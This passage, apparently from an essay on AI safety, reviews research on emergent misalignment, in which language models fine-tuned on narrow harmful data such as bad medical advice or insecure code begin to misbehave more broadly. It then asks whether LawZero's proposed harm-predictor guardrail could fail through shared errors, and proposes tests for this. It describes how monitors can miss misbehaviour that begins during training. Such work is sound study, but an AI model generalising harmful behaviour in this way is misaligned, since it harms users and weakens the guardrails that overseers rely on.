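Other groups then looked for a cause inside the models. At each step, a network's internal state is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow. In 2025 Anna Soligo and colleagues compared these arrows for harmful and harmless answers, and called the average difference a "misalignment direction". Models trained on different harmful datasets had very similar directions, with a cosine similarity mostly above 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for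 opposites.) Adding or removing the direction changed how often the models misbehaved. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) builds on these results by looking for the components that produce the direction.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that there is one general direction. They trained models on a wider range of datasets and found that the similarity depends heavily on the format of the data.

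| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

A model trained on bad medical advice misbehaved more often after researchers removed the direction they had found in a model trained on insecure code, and less often after they removed the medical model's own direction.

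Li and colleagues also found that they could predict where a model would misbehave. They measured how close each of 822 test questions was to the harmful training data in the model's internal state before any harmful training. Questions closer to that data tended to get more harmful answers after the training. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. Another AI model scored the answers, and its scores correlated only moderately (0.60) with human scores.

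If this is right, errors on similar questions share a cause, and the link weakens as the questions become less alike. Shared errors are then a risk for the mental-health guardrail, because the 10,000 replies it judges would come from similar conversations. They are less of a risk when the harm requires mistakes in very different fields, such as a plan that needs false judgements about software, finance and the intentions of the staff.

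The effect is also far from universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. It tended to be more severe in larger models (a correlation of 0.67). But Li and colleagues found harmful answers in models with 14 to 32 billion weights, so the result probably depends on the training data and the test. The models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* learned the narrow task before they began to misbehave elsewhere. In most cases, stopping the training early prevented this and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. Developers who watched only the task score might therefore not notice when the misbehaviour began.

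A defender of LawZero can reply that all these models were first trained to imitate human text. Someone who gives dangerous medical advice on purpose is likely to be malicious in other ways, so a model that imitates people can pick up the whole character from that one trait. Bengio and colleagues cite Betley's finding as evidence of misbehaviour in existing systems. Their predictor would learn from records of who said what, and nobody would train it to give harmful answers.

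This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks emergent misalignment shows that a disinterested predictor would develop an aim, but it doesn't remove the more general worry about shared errors. The predictor has to represent malice, deception and harm to forecast them, and it will probably use the same internal features for many questions. If one of those features is faulty, many of its harm estimates could be wrong together, even if no character is causing the errors. The reply is also much weaker if LawZero saves money by adapting an existing language model.

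### Tests that can refute rarity

Bengio and colleagues propose testing their assumptions by training many networks from independent random starts, grouping them into narrow bands by loss, and looking for dangerous predictors in each band, especially the bands where training tends to end. Finding many in one band would refute the claim that the dangerous share is small.

Finding no dangerous networks would prove much less. If 10,000 randomly chosen networks from a band all turned out safe, testers could be 95% confident only that the dangerous share was below about 3 in 10,000. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million networks, and no feasible sample could confirm a figure like 10⁻²⁰⁰. A deliberate search for dangerous networks could find rarer ones, but it wouldn't show what share of the band they make up. Bengio and colleagues accept that experiments can refute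 the claim but cannot establish it on their own.

Accurate networks are also far too rare to find by drawing weights at random. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics, and Pakman and colleagues used one of these for their image classifiers. Their program changes a few weights at a time and keeps an estimate of how common each combination of training and test accuracy is. It always accepts a move to a rarer combination and usually rejects a move to a much more common one. Each visit raises the estimate for that combination, until the program visits all of them about equally often and the estimates settle. To measure R_shell, testers would replace test accuracy with a measure of danger. Computing time is a serious obstacle. One run took 645 hours with 600 training images and networks of about 152,000 weights.

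Another test would check whether, within a single loss band, quantities that influence training, such as gradient size or the curvature of the loss, predict which networks are dangerous. Suppose 10 of 1,000 networks are dangerous, and 8 of those 10 are among the 100 with the lowest curvature. If training always produced a network from that group of 100, the chance of getting a dangerous one would rise from 1% to 8%. If none of the quantities tested predicted danger, C_bad would be more likely to be small, though the testers might have overlooked the quantity that mattered. Bengio and colleagues also suggest that adding random noise to training could reduce any accidental concentration on dangerous networks, but they haven't studied how well this would work.

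These tests need a stand-in for danger, since researchers can't let a predictor cause a catastrophe to find out whether it is dangerous. The stand-in could be a fixed set of manipulative conversations that a sound guardrail would block.

An experiment modelled on emergent misalignment could test for shared errors more directly. Researchers would take a small predictor trained on LawZero's kind of data and an ordinary language model of equal size, and train both further to underestimate harm in one field, such as financial advice. They would then measure both models' harm estimates in medicine, software and politics. If the predictor's errors stayed within finance while the language model's spread, imitation would probably explain the spread. If both spread, the number of errors that a harm requires would be weak evidence of how rare dangerous predictors are.
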